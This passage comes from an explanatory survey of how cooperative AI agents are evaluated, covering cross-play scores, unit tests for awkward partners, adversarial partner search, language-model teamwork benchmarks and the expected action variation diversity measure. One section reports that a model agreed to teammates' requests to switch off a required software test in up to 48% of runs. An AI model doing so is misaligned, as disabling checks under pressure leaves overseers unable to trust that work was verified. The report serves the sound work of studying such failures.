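| State-augmented | 170 / 112 | 165 / −16 | 161 / −55 |
| Other-play | 149 / 47 | 121 / −9 | 121 / −3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22 / 1 | 86 / 6 | 35 / 6 |

State augmentation helped a lot in Demo Cook Simple, where the ingredients carry the information, but did nothing for cross-play in Grounded Coordination Ring. Recordings of the episodes show that this was because self-play agents signalled the recipe in arbitrary ways, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Partners from other runs misread these signals and stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish.

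A low cross-play score can therefore have different causes, and the remedy depends on which one applies. Retraining with more varied starting states is an easy way to find out, because it should help with unfamiliar situations but do little about an arbitrary code. Gessler and colleagues mention a third possibility, that some training runs turned out badly. Those runs usually have low scores on the diagonal.

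### Why a good cross-play score can mislead

A high inter-seed score may only mean that the agents share habits. In the letter game, a developer could write a program in which A always means 1, B means 2, C means 3 and D means 4. Every copy would score 16 with every other copy, and the gap would be zero. If a copy were then paired with another company's sender, which used the letters in reverse order, the score would fall to −16.

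Agents trained with the same algorithm can share the same weaknesses. Gessler and colleagues played Cramped Room, the simplest layout, with agents that Carroll's team had released. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in a corner or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. If the agents from a training program never leave plates on counters themselves, cross-play among them won't reveal this problem, however many seeds the evaluator uses.

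Testing with other algorithms reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Kang and colleagues paired agents from six training methods with one another. Agents from most of the older methods did much worse with partners from other methods than with partners from other runs of their own method. Agents from the researchers' new method held up best. But all six methods used the same underlying learning algorithm, so their agents may have had more in common with each other than with a person or another company's product.

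The cross-play score is also an average. In Counter Circuit, some of the ordinary agents did about as well with certain strangers as with their own partners, while other pairings delivered almost nothing. The mean of 59 describes neither group. The standard deviation of 57 suggests a problem, but only the matrix shows which pairings failed.

The overall cross-play score can also mislead a developer who plans to release just one of the agents. Suppose that eight of ten runs produce agents that circle the kitchen clockwise and two produce agents that circle anticlockwise. A pair earns 200 if the directions match and 0 if they don't. The cross-play score is then 129, but a clockwise agent averages 156 with the other nine and an anticlockwise agent only 22. The overall score measures the training method, so a developer choosing an agent should look at each agent's own row and column. Even the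 156 depends on how often the method produces clockwise agents. If real partners were evenly split, both kinds of agent would average 100.

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is the least reliable of the three numbers, because it can be small when both scores are poor. Kang and colleagues report that in Forced Coordination, agents trained with a maximum-entropy population scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play, a gap of 5. Agents trained with the paper's new method scored 193 and 160, a gap of 33, but were the better choice for working with new partners. In Counter Circuit, fictitious co-play had a gap of 4 and the new method a gap of 78, but the new method scored higher in cross-play, 168 to 107.

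Some of these small gaps arise because self-play isn't a fair reference point for every method. A fictitious co-play agent trains with a set of frozen partners and never with a copy of itself, so its copy is also a new partner. Evaluators should report the self-play and cross-play scores along with the gap, and rank methods by the cross-play score. A best response to each partner is a better reference point, but it requires more training.

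### Language models as partners

The meaning of cross-play is less obvious for language models, because two copies of a model have the same weights and there is no separate training run for each game. Hayler and colleagues treat each response as equivalent to a training run. If a model writes a program to play the game, pairing two of its programs from separate sessions gives inter-seed cross-play, and pairing programs from different models gives something like inter-algorithm cross-play. If the model chooses each move itself, Hayler and colleagues count two copies with the same prompt as self-play, partly because companies may train their models to work well with copies of themselves.

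Several models did badly at Cat and Dog when paired with different models, scoring well below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat, so it could coordinate with itself. But when it turned on the light for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. In their written reasoning, both models described their own code as the natural one. Testing Gemini 3 Pro only with itself would not have revealed the problem.

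Self-play isn't always easy for language models either. GPT-5.2 originally removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the prompt explained that its partner was an identical copy, this fell to about 5%. Instead, it turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

Models that write programs can also share habits that have little to do with the game. In another small game, programs from separate sessions achieved near-perfect cross-play because the models paired letters with numbers in alphabetical order. Hayler and colleagues point out that this rule can fail when agents read the instructions in different languages. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

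Chirra and colleagues got much better results with newer models, which could test and revise their programs before submitting them. No earlier method in the table above scored more than 6 in cross-play on the Test-Time Simple layout of OvercookedV2. On that layout, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 155 with programs from other sessions, and those by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172. Pairs of programs by different models also beat the best earlier inter-seed score in every setting tested in OvercookedV2 and the cooperative card game Yokai. The pairing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best.

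All of these models were probably trained on many of the same texts, which could explain some of this success. To check, Chirra and colleagues gave each session a differently worded prompt, quizzed the models about the benchmark, and designed two new kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six original layouts, and the programs also worked together in the new ones. This makes it unlikely that the models had just memorised solutions, but it doesn't rule out that a more general shared background helped. The researchers acknowledge this and note that people also rely on shared understanding when they work with strangers.

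When Chirra and colleagues asked models for the highest possible self-play score instead of compatibility with strangers, the more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and larger gaps between self-play and cross-play scores. A model's cross-play score under one prompt therefore doesn't show how its agents will behave under another.

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is hard to interpret when the models differ in skill. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested Hanabi teams that combined one copy of Grok 3 Mini with one to four copies of o4-mini. In self-play, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these averages, although the evidence is preliminary. Their scores are a loss compared with Grok's self-play average but a gain compared with o4-mini's. Adding a stronger player to a weak team could produce both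 differences without any clash of conventions.

Pairing different models can also change their behaviour in games where each player has its own reward. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested all twelve ordered pairings of four models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. When they played with a small model that usually defected, they defected too. Defecting is a reasonable response to such a partner rather than a failure to coordinate, but nobody could have predicted it from self-play scores alone.

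Some benchmarks still use only self-play for their cooperative games. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models that take images as well as text. In its version of Overcooked, the same model controls both cooks for ten episodes of 50 steps. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and optimal play gets 100. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 17.1, which is about 7 points per episode, and one delivered soup is worth 20. With scores this low, self-play was enough to show that the models couldn't do the task, and cross-play would have added little. But once a model cooks well with a copy of itself, self-play can't show whether it can adapt to other partners or relies on a routine that only its copy shares. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that testing with a more diverse group of players would give a fuller picture of how well the models adapt.

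One reason to avoid a full matrix is the number of episodes it requires. Fifteen models need 150 episodes for ten rounds of self-play each, but 2,250 for every combination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) avoids this by testing only selected pairs, some from the same company and some from different ones. Each model first tries to solve a maze alone, both with a complete map and with the information split between two partial maps. It then works with a copy of itself, each holding one of the partial maps. An evaluator can therefore check whether a model that fails with a different model could solve the maze, combine the two maps by itself, and work with its own copy.

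## Unit tests for difficult partners and unusual situations

A faulty program often gives the right output for almost every input and fails on a few unusual ones, and a cooperative agent can fail in a similar way. Programmers look for such failures with unit tests, which run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected answer. In 2021, Knott and colleagues applied this idea to Overcooked by putting agents directly into awkward situations and checking what they did. Their results were the first direct case against using validation reward, the average reward with held-out partners, to measure robustness.

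Unit tests are much more efficient than waiting for a rare situation to arise. Suppose a partner leaves a finished soup on a counter in one game out of 1,000. An evaluator would need about 50,000 ordinary games to see this 50 times. A unit test starts with the soup already on the counter, so 50 short runs are enough.

### Writing a test

Knott and colleagues first list situations an agent should be able to handle. Some concern the kitchen, such as counters full of objects or an agent holding something useless. Others concern the partner, who might be an expert, a beginner, or someone who has left the keyboard.

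They then turn each situation into one or two starting positions where a person with time to think could easily tell what the agent should do. In one, a pot still needs an onion, the partner is already holding a dish, and the agent is in the best place to fetch the onion. The agent passes if it puts an onion in the pot within a time limit. If the partner were holding nothing, the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on how the partner likes to play. Knott and colleagues left out ambiguous situations like this, which they found to be fairly rare.

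Knott and colleagues wrote several versions of each test with different starting positions, because a trained agent's behaviour can change with details that shouldn't matter, such as which counter an object is on. Ordinary software would usually need only one or two tests per situation.

Finally, they got ideas for more tests by watching trained agents play and by playing with them, deliberately behaving in ways that most people wouldn't. They developed the method on Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, then designed four new kitchens and wrote tests for those, in case the method only suited the original ones.

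The finished suite covers ten situations in three categories:

| Category | Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it on a counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Play as normal |
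| State | An unlikely number of objects are on the counters | Play as normal |
| Partner | The partner is blocking the supply of something the agent needs | Take one from a counter |
| Partner | Both hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
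| Partner, with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

In a state test, the right behaviour is about the same whoever the partner is. For example, a soup on the counter needs delivering. In a partner test, the right behaviour depends on what the partner is like. If a partner carrying a soup stubbornly keeps walking towards the serving area, the agent has to get out of the way. The memory tests involve partners whose type the agent can't identify from a single moment. A partner who has left the keyboard looks the same as one who is about to move, and the agent can only tell them apart by watching for a while.

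To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues ran them on a planner, a hand-written program that lists the remaining tasks, chooses one and works out a route. At its most capable settings, the planner passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. The memory score is surprising because the planner has almost no memory. It only detects when it has been stuck for some time, and then moves at random. An agent can pass a memory test without working out that its partner has gone if it would have done the next task itself anyway. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an agent has recognised what kind of partner it has.

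### The experiment

The four new kitchens differ in how much the cooks get in each other's way. Room is a large open space, while Bottleneck has a narrow corridor that only one cook can use at a time. In Center Objects, the quickest route for carrying things runs through the middle, and usually only one cook can use it. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach but the cooks have to move around them.

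Knott and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents in each kitchen, some with a single partner and others with a population of partners. The partners were either models cloned from recorded human games or planners with human-like weaknesses, such as pausing, taking poor routes and refusing to step aside. Some agents also began their training games from states that had come up in games between people, which the researchers call "diverse starts".

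They trained each kind of agent with five random seeds, ran every unit test 50 times, and used the share of successes as the score. For a test that an agent passes half the time, 50 runs give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and averaging over many tests makes the overall score more precise. They compared these scores with the average reward from 20 held-out partners, half of them cloned models and half planners.

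### Where the two measures disagreed

Knott and colleagues' main prediction was that test scores and validation reward would often disagree. The clearest case was diverse starts. Agents trained with this technique did better on the state tests, as the researchers had also predicted, and generally did better on the partner tests too. But their validation reward stayed level if they had trained with cloned partners and fell if they had trained with planners, so a developer looking only at validation reward would have had no reason to use the technique. A shorter version of the study divides the same results by the number of partners, with the reward level for one partner and lower for twenty.

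In Center Pots, however, diverse starts lowered the partner-test scores of agents that had trained with a planner. Practice with unusual states doesn't have to lower the reward, though. Gessler and colleagues' version raised scores with new partners, possibly because the practice states came from games played by those same partners. Knott and colleagues took their practice states from games between people, while half of their validation partners were planners.

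A mixed training population had the opposite effect. Agents that trained with ten cloned models and ten planners earned much more validation reward than agents that trained with twenty cloned models, but their test scores were about the same. Knott and colleagues had expected the mixture to improve robustness. They think the reward probably rose because the validation partners were also an equal mixture of cloned models and planners. The whole improvement in average reward came from Bottleneck.

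A third disagreement involved agents with only one training partner. Agents that trained with a planner had almost the same validation reward as agents that trained with a cloned model, but did better on the state tests. This advantage mostly disappeared when both kinds of agent used diverse starts. Knott and colleagues suggest that training with a planner taught the agents to handle some of the same situations that diverse starts did.

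The measures sometimes agreed. Replacing one cloned partner with a population of them improved both measures, as the researchers had predicted. Replacing one planner with a population of planners made no difference or lowered both, perhaps because the planners were so varied that the agent couldn't learn to work with them all. Larger populations of hand-picked planners slowly improved every score, up to the largest population of 500. Some agreement is expected because a change that makes an agent better at the game should help on any measure.

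No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests. Knott and colleagues also tested the cloned models and the planners, which had been built as stand-ins for people. The table shows the results, averaged over the four kitchens, for the best cloned model in each kitchen and for a planner with settings fitted to human play.

| Model | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
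| Cloned model | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Fitted planner | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The rewards differ by less than a third of a soup, but the planner passed almost four times as many state tests. This is the study's strongest evidence that two players with similar average rewards can behave very differently in unusual situations. It also casts doubt on the validation reward, because half of the validation partners were cloned models. If even the best of these fail most state tests, they are poor substitutes for people once a game becomes unusual.

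### What the tests leave out

These results show that unit tests and validation reward measure different things, but not that the tests are better at predicting failures after release. Checking that would require releasing several agents, recording how they fail with real users, and comparing those failures with the earlier test scores, which Knott and colleagues didn't do. Their check with the planner is partly circular, because the same people's idea of sensible behaviour shaped both the planner and the tests.

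The comparison may also favour agents trained with diverse starts, because a unit test begins in a messy kitchen and these agents have practised starting in one. An agent that always begins training in a clean kitchen meets a messy one only partway through a game, when its neural network already holds some memory of how the mess came about. Some of the advantage of diverse starts might therefore come from familiarity with the test format, which would be of little use after release.

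The suite also tests only what its designers thought of or noticed. Knott and colleagues accept that it will "never be final" and that even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent is robust. They propose adding tests as people discover or imagine new failures, and argue that the suite is still a major improvement on random games, which only cover the unusual situations that happen to come up. This seems right, provided developers keep some tests private. Otherwise they could train an agent on the published situations and raise its score without making it more robust.

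Leaving out ambiguous situations is a more serious limit for cooperation. When two cooks meet in a corridor, either can step aside, and the right choice depends on what the other does. Many of the clashes that cross-play reveals are like this. Knott and colleagues suggest letting an agent pass if it does any of several reasonable things. But stepping left and stepping right are both reasonable, so two agents could each pass such a test and still keep blocking each other, which only pairing them would reveal.

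The overall score also counts every situation equally. An agent that never delivers soups left on counters but passes the state tests for the other four situations would score 80%, the same as an agent that fails only when it starts in an unlikely place. The first problem could lose a soup in many games, while the second might hardly ever matter. Evaluators can avoid some of this by publishing the result for each situation. Programmers rarely average their unit test results, since a single failed test is a reason to fix the program.

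### Searching for difficult partners

Writing tests by hand is slow, but an unrestricted automatic search may only find a partner who blocks the serving area. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, try to avoid this by requiring the difficult partner to be a best response to at least one possible teammate. A cook who always moves anticlockwise meets this requirement, because moving that way works well with a teammate who does the same.

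Their method trains the difficult partner alongside a third player, the "manipulator". The partner tries to get as much reward as it can with the manipulator. The manipulator changes its play so that whatever the partner learns from it will work badly with the agent under test. The partner also practices a little with that agent, so that it doesn't fail just because the agent is unfamiliar.

Lauffer and colleagues used this search on a self-play agent in Cramped Room. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6, less than a quarter of a soup, with the partner the search found. The agent relied on the two cooks moving around each other clockwise, and this partner went anticlockwise. Gessler and colleagues had found almost no loss with new partners in cross-play tests in the same kitchen. The two studies trained different agents, but the contrast suggests that an agent can do well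 with every partner from other training runs and still fail with a sensible partner.

Requiring a partner to be a best response to some teammate doesn't by itself rule out sabotage in Overcooked. If a teammate stands in front of the serving area all game, every policy earns 0 with that teammate, so every policy is a best response to it, including one that also blocks the serving area. The partner's training method has to prevent sabotage, and an evaluator should watch the recordings before blaming the agent for a low score.

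The result also depends on the search's objective. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play agent earned 0.98 in training and 0.96 with a partner chosen to lower its reward, but only 0.16 with a partner chosen to increase its regret, the gap between what it earned and what it could have earned. So when a search finds no serious weakness, the agent may still have one.

Search can also produce difficult situations. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews work that uses search to test robots that collaborate with people. The searches look for scenarios that are realistic, challenging and different from one another, so that the tester doesn't get many versions of the same failure. They found failures in deployed systems that were not known before. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021) used a similar search to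 generate kitchens that bring out different kinds of teamwork. People still have to decide what the robot or agent should have done in each scenario, but they no longer have to think of all the scenarios themselves.

### Tests for language models

Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) turned unit tests into multiple-choice questions for language models in *LLM-Coordination*. They picked 66 situations by hand, including 25 from Overcooked and 28 from Hanabi, and wrote three questions about each. The questions cover the state of the game, what the partner wants or needs, and the best next action. Like Knott and colleagues, they kept only situations with a clear answer.

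GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model tested, correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game, but no model reached 40% on the questions about the best next action. Yet a pair of GPT-4-turbo agents scored higher than the trained agents in three of the five standard Overcooked kitchens. The questions are about deliberately awkward moments, so a model can get many of them wrong and still do well in an ordinary game.

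Agashe and colleagues also checked whether models that answered the questions better played better. They found strong correlations for some kinds of question and some games, but they tested only four models. With four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this is weak evidence that the questions predict how well a model plays. They also acknowledge that picking situations by hand makes the benchmark hard to expand.

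Liu, Zhang and Huang (2024) argued in *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* that Overcooked scores reveal too little about whether an agent adapts to its partner. They built 41 scenarios where the two cooks are about to get in each other's way, either because they are heading for the same task or because their routes collide. The partner doesn't adapt by itself, so the agent has to change its own plan or tell the partner to move. A program detects the conflict and works out a good solution, which reduces the need for human judgement.

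GPT-4o correctly judged whether there was a conflict in 80% of cases. It found a suitable new task in 68%, and in 43% it found a route that let both cooks finish in time. Liu and colleagues also measured how long the model took. Unit tests for slower tasks can ignore this, but in a fast game the cooks may collide before the model reaches a good decision. GPT-4o took 0.4 seconds to judge whether there was a conflict and about 2 seconds to choose a new task. The smallest model they tried took only 0.04 seconds to check for a conflict, but was right just 55% of the time.

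These models are now well behind the best ones. The hand-written planner did well on Knott and colleagues' tests, so Chirra and colleagues' recent programs for OvercookedV2, written by much stronger models, might do well on similar tests. But Chirra and colleagues compared their programs with earlier agents by average return, which doesn't show whether they would.

Other researchers keep the full game but record particular mistakes. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) studies agents whose teammates may have different goals. It reports average return and how often an agent pursues a goal that earns it nothing, a shared goal that its teammates won't help with, or a goal of its own when it could have cooperated. The last two mistakes need opposite corrections, but average return doesn't distinguish them. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) pairs agents with a scripted partner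 that follows a fixed cooperative strategy, to test whether the agents recognise the strategy and respond to it.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends behavioural scoring to situations where the players' interests partly conflict. The researchers classify strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative in advance, then score an agent by how many players end up cooperating. This way, they don't have to decide how much one player's gain is worth compared with another's.

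### Difficult teammates for current models

The closest recent equivalent to Knott and colleagues' suite is the benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026). Its 240 tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, such as resisting pressure to take an unsafe shortcut, helping without being asked, and checking work that another model has left unfinished. The tasks come from sources like accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. The model being tested joins a team of two to five, where one teammate follows a script designed to cause a problem.

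The scripted teammate responds only with lines written in advance. Other language models label each message from the model under test, for example as giving in or objecting, and the label determines the teammate's next line. A program checks the outcome at the end.

Each task has three versions. The model first works alone with all the facts, then with a well-behaved scripted teammate, and then with the difficult one. Only tasks it can solve alone count towards its score. This separates teamwork from general ability better than Knott and colleagues' tests did, where an agent could score low partly because it was bad at cooking. All 19 models did worse with the difficult teammate than with the well-behaved one, by 20.2 to 46.6 percentage points.

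The results for separate aspects of teamwork are more useful than the overall score. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests on unsafe pressure and on reporting misconduct, but only 45% of the tests in which a teammate with important information becomes upset and withdraws. They also missed chances to help. In one task, a supplier announces that prices will rise on Monday, the day an absent colleague's £18,640 order is due. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, while Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that a colleague's surgery list put a patient with a latex allergy in the wrong place, but GPT-6 Astra never opened the list.

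A strict test can also make a small loss look like a serious failure. In the negotiation tasks, the model should find the split of resources with the highest combined value and hold to it when the other side threatens to leave. The leading models fully passed only 14% of these tests, because they usually accepted the other side's offer. But their agreements were worth 95% of the best possible total on average. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 gave up a split worth 39 points for one worth 37. Wu and colleagues report both the average reward, which better measures the loss here, and the test result, which shows how it happened.

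The researchers also checked how reliable the tests were. Models ranked similarly on the 160 public tasks and the 80 private ones, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one set of tasks. But only 79% of tests gave the same verdict in all three runs. The researchers also read all 315 failed runs on unsafe pressure and misconduct, and corrected 19 that had been wrongly graded as failures. An evaluator who sees an unexpected failure should therefore check the test as well as the agent.

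A good result with one difficult teammate may not carry over to a larger group. In a software task, a teammate asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required test. The model agreed in 22% of runs when one teammate made the request, and in 43% to 48% when four or more supported it. With fifteen neutral teammates instead, it agreed in 8%, so pressure from teammates mattered more than team size. Wu and colleagues leave to future work whether a model's score predicts how well a larger team performs.

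## Expected action variation: measuring how differently partners act

Cross-play and unit tests measure how well an agent works with particular partners. A developer also has to choose an agent's training partners, usually before that agent exists. Most researchers recommend a diverse set, but ten partners from ten training runs might all play in much the same way. Researchers often check for this with a measure that suits only one game, such as which units different agents build in the strategy game StarCraft II, so they need a new measure for each game.

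McKee and colleagues designed expected action variation (EAV) to work in any game. It compares what the agents in a population do in the same situations. It is 0 if all the agents have identical action probabilities, and 1 if no two of them ever choose the same action. The calculation doesn't involve rewards or an ego agent, so EAV describes only the partners.

### Calculating EAV

Suppose a developer has trained one population of two cooks and another of eight, all in the same kitchen. To compare the populations, the developer first collects a set of states. For each episode, the developer picks two cooks at random from one population, lets them play, and saves a few randomly chosen states. Both populations play the same number of episodes, and all the saved states go into one pool. If the cooks had trained in several kitchens, the developer would also pick a kitchen at random for each episode.

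Next, the developer puts every cook into every state in the pool, including states from the other population. In each state, the cook chooses an action many times without carrying it out, and the developer records how often it chose each one. Overcooked has six actions, so the record for one cook in one state is six proportions that add up to 1.

The developer then compares each pair of cooks within a population, one state at a time, using the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often the two cooks take each action. Suppose one cook moves up 70% of the time and interacts 30% of the time, while the other moves up 40% of the time and interacts 60% of the time. Both differences are 0.3, so the distance is half of 0.6, or 0.3. This is how much of one cook's probability would have to move from one action to the other for both cooks to have the same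 action probabilities in that state.

Finally, the developer averages the distances over all states and all pairs, counting each pair once and never pairing a cook with itself. For a population of $N$ agents and a pool of states $S$,

$$
\text{EAV} \;=\; \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{a} \bigl|\, \pi_i(a \mid s) - \pi_j(a \mid s) \,\bigr|,
$$

where $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $i$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(N-1)/2$ is the number of pairs.

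The pseudocode that McKee and colleagues published omits a factor of one half before the last sum. Without it, two agents who never choose the same action would score 2, but the paper gives a range of 0 to 1, so the formula needs the half. The published results are all 0.54 or lower, so they could have come from either version. Comparisons within the study are unaffected, but the published values may be twice as large as those the corrected formula would give.

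Total variation distance suits games with a short list of separate actions. It works badly for actions like steering. If one car turns by 10 degrees and another by 11, they have no action in common, so their distance is 1, the same as for two cars that turn in opposite directions. For such cases, McKee and colleagues suggest the earth mover's distance, which also takes into account how far apart the actions are. *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2025) uses a distance of this kind for teams of simulated robots and averages it over pairs in the same way as EAV. The resulting values can be greater than 1.

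### A worked example

Take two agents, two actions and a pool of three states. The brackets in the table give the probability of each action.

| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total variation distance | Chance that independent choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Average | | | 0.50 | 0.71 |

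The EAV is 0.50. McKee and colleagues describe EAV as the probability that two randomly chosen agents select different actions in the same state, and say that at 0.5 the agents are as likely to agree as to disagree. In this example, however, the agents disagree about 71% of the time if they choose independently.

Most of the difference comes from the second state. Both agents choose their action there by tossing a fair coin, so their policies are identical and the total variation distance is 0, but their actions still differ half the time if they toss separate coins. Total variation distance is the lowest probability of disagreement that can be achieved by coordinating the agents' random choices, for instance by having both use the same coin. The probability is therefore at least as high when they choose independently.

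EAV is exactly the probability that two agents choose different actions in any state where at least one of them is deterministic, meaning it always chooses the same action there, or where they have no actions in common. If all the agents are deterministic, EAV is the share of states in which a pair chooses different actions, averaged over pairs. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) use this share to compare policies in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. Trained agents often choose randomly among several actions in the same state, and EAV then understates how often they would disagree.

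The lower number is arguably the better measure of diversity, because a population of identical coin-tossers contains only one way of playing, and EAV correctly gives it 0. But a developer who wants to know how unpredictable the partners will seem to a new agent should also look at the higher number.

Estimating the probabilities from sampled actions adds another error, which tends to make agents look more different than they are. If a developer samples ten actions from each of the two coin-tossers, the recorded shares will usually differ, and the measured distance will average about 0.18 instead of 0. With 100 samples each, it will average about 0.06. Bettini and colleagues criticise the use of sampled actions as less accurate. Many neural-network policies output the probabilities directly, so a developer can often use those instead. McKee and colleagues warn against testing whether a population's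 EAV differs from 0, because trivial differences between agents could produce a positive result.

### Population size and EAV

McKee and colleagues trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games to see whether larger populations are more diverse. They also trained populations of sixteen for one of the games, Capture the Flag, in which two teams of two try to steal each other's flag. Traffic Navigation has eight players and Overcooked has two. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples for 1 point each. Apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, so the group does best when everyone limits their picking, but each player gains in the short term by picking as many as possible.

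Each population trained on a single level, and the researchers used the same levels at every population size. Every agent got the same amount of practice regardless of population size. For each episode, the training program drew the players at random and could draw the same agent more than once, so in Overcooked, an agent from a population of eight played with a copy of itself about one time in eight.

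After training, the researchers calculated EAV and measured performance by mixing agents from different populations on a level all the agents had trained on. In the table, the first number is EAV and the second is the average reward, except in Capture the Flag, where it is an Elo rating like those used in chess. EAV and the rewards in HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation are averaged over five training runs, and the reward in Overcooked is averaged over 20.

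| Agents in population | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 / 191.6 | 0.00 / 56.8 | 0.00 / 199.5 | 0.00 / 751 |
| 2 | 0.20 / 190.5 | 0.08 / 55.7 | 0.15 / 263.6 | 0.19 / 936 |
| 4 | 0.36 / 186.7 | 0.13 / 57.5 | 0.36 / 281.1 | 0.34 / 1042 |
| 8 | 0.49 / 184.2 | 0.18 / 58.8 | 0.54 / 302.9 | 0.44 / 1123 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 0.48 / 1145 |

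EAV rose with population size in every game. McKee and colleagues tested this with an analysis of variance, which checks whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, and found F(3,16) = 367.7 for HarvestPatch, F(3,16) = 70.5 for Traffic Navigation, F(3,16) = 126.7 for Overcooked and F(4,20) = 634.6 for Capture the Flag, all with p < 0.00000001. These tests include the populations of one, which score 0 by definition because they have no pairs to compare. But the increases from two agents to four and from four to eight were also significant in every game, as was the increase from eight to sixteen in Capture the Flag (p = 0.015).

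EAV is an average over pairs, so adding agents doesn't automatically raise it. If the agents had all trained separately, the expected distance between two of them would be the same in a population of two as in a population of eight. The increase therefore means that pairs from larger populations differed more on average. McKee and colleagues suggest that the diversity came partly from random starting networks and independent exploration, but a population of two has both too. Perhaps two agents that train mostly with each other become alike, while agents with seven other partners are under less pressure to match any one of them.

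### Population size and performance

In HarvestPatch, EAV rose from 0 to 0.49 without any gain in reward (F(3,16) = 0.06, p = 1.0). Reward didn't change significantly in Traffic Navigation either (F(3,16) = 0.22, p = 1.0). With only five runs per population size, these tests could have missed a moderate effect. In HarvestPatch, the difference in reward between the smallest and largest populations has a standard error of about 22 points, so the test could easily have missed a true gain of 10%. However, the measured reward fell slightly.

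In Overcooked, the average reward rose by half, from 199.5 with one agent to 302.9 with eight, and the overall effect of population size was significant (F(3,76) = 5.2, p = 0.008). Most of this increase came with the first few partners. In pairwise comparisons, only the differences between one agent and four (p = 0.02) and between one and eight (p = 0.002) were significant. From two agents to eight, EAV more than tripled, but the reward rose by only 39 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.49).

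The test might have missed an effect there because it treated the four population sizes as unrelated groups, even though the researchers used the same 20 kitchens at every size. Rewards varied widely (standard deviations between 78 and 98), probably in large part because each of the 20 runs used a different kitchen. Comparing the sizes within each kitchen would have removed this source of noise.

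Ratings in Capture the Flag rose steadily with population size, although the researchers gave no significance test for them. Under the Elo formula, a team from a population of sixteen should beat a team from a population of one about 91% of the time, but beat a team from a population of eight only about 53%. These results are limited as evidence about cooperation because teammates came from the same population and the unfamiliar players were all opponents.

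McKee and colleagues conclude that training with diverse partners improves performance in some cases but not all. This describes their results fairly, but the experiment didn't isolate diversity. Changing the population size changed both EAV and the share of practice that an agent spent with its own copy, which in Overcooked fell from all of it to an eighth. Practicing with another agent, whatever the EAV, could explain the jump in performance between populations of one and two. The test was also narrow, since the agents played on a familiar level with others that had learned from the same algorithm.

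For the same reasons, the experiment doesn't establish that EAV predicts how well agents will do with new partners. In populations of eight, EAV was higher in HarvestPatch than in Capture the Flag, yet agents performed better only in Capture the Flag. A developer could not have told from the EAV values alone which games would benefit.

### Changing diversity without changing the size

McKee and colleagues also checked whether EAV could detect a known source of diversity. They gave some agents a social preference, a target for how rewards should be divided between the agent and the rest of the group. The target is an angle, where 0° means the agent cares only about its own reward and 90° means it cares only about the others'. Earlier work, using measures designed for particular games, had found that agents with different preferences learn to behave differently.

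This time every population had four agents, which trained on 1,000 HarvestPatch levels. EAV was 0.30 both for agents without a social preference and for agents that all had a target of 45°. It was 0.37 for mixed populations, which had targets of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. The mixed populations differed significantly from both others (p < 0.001), which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.99).

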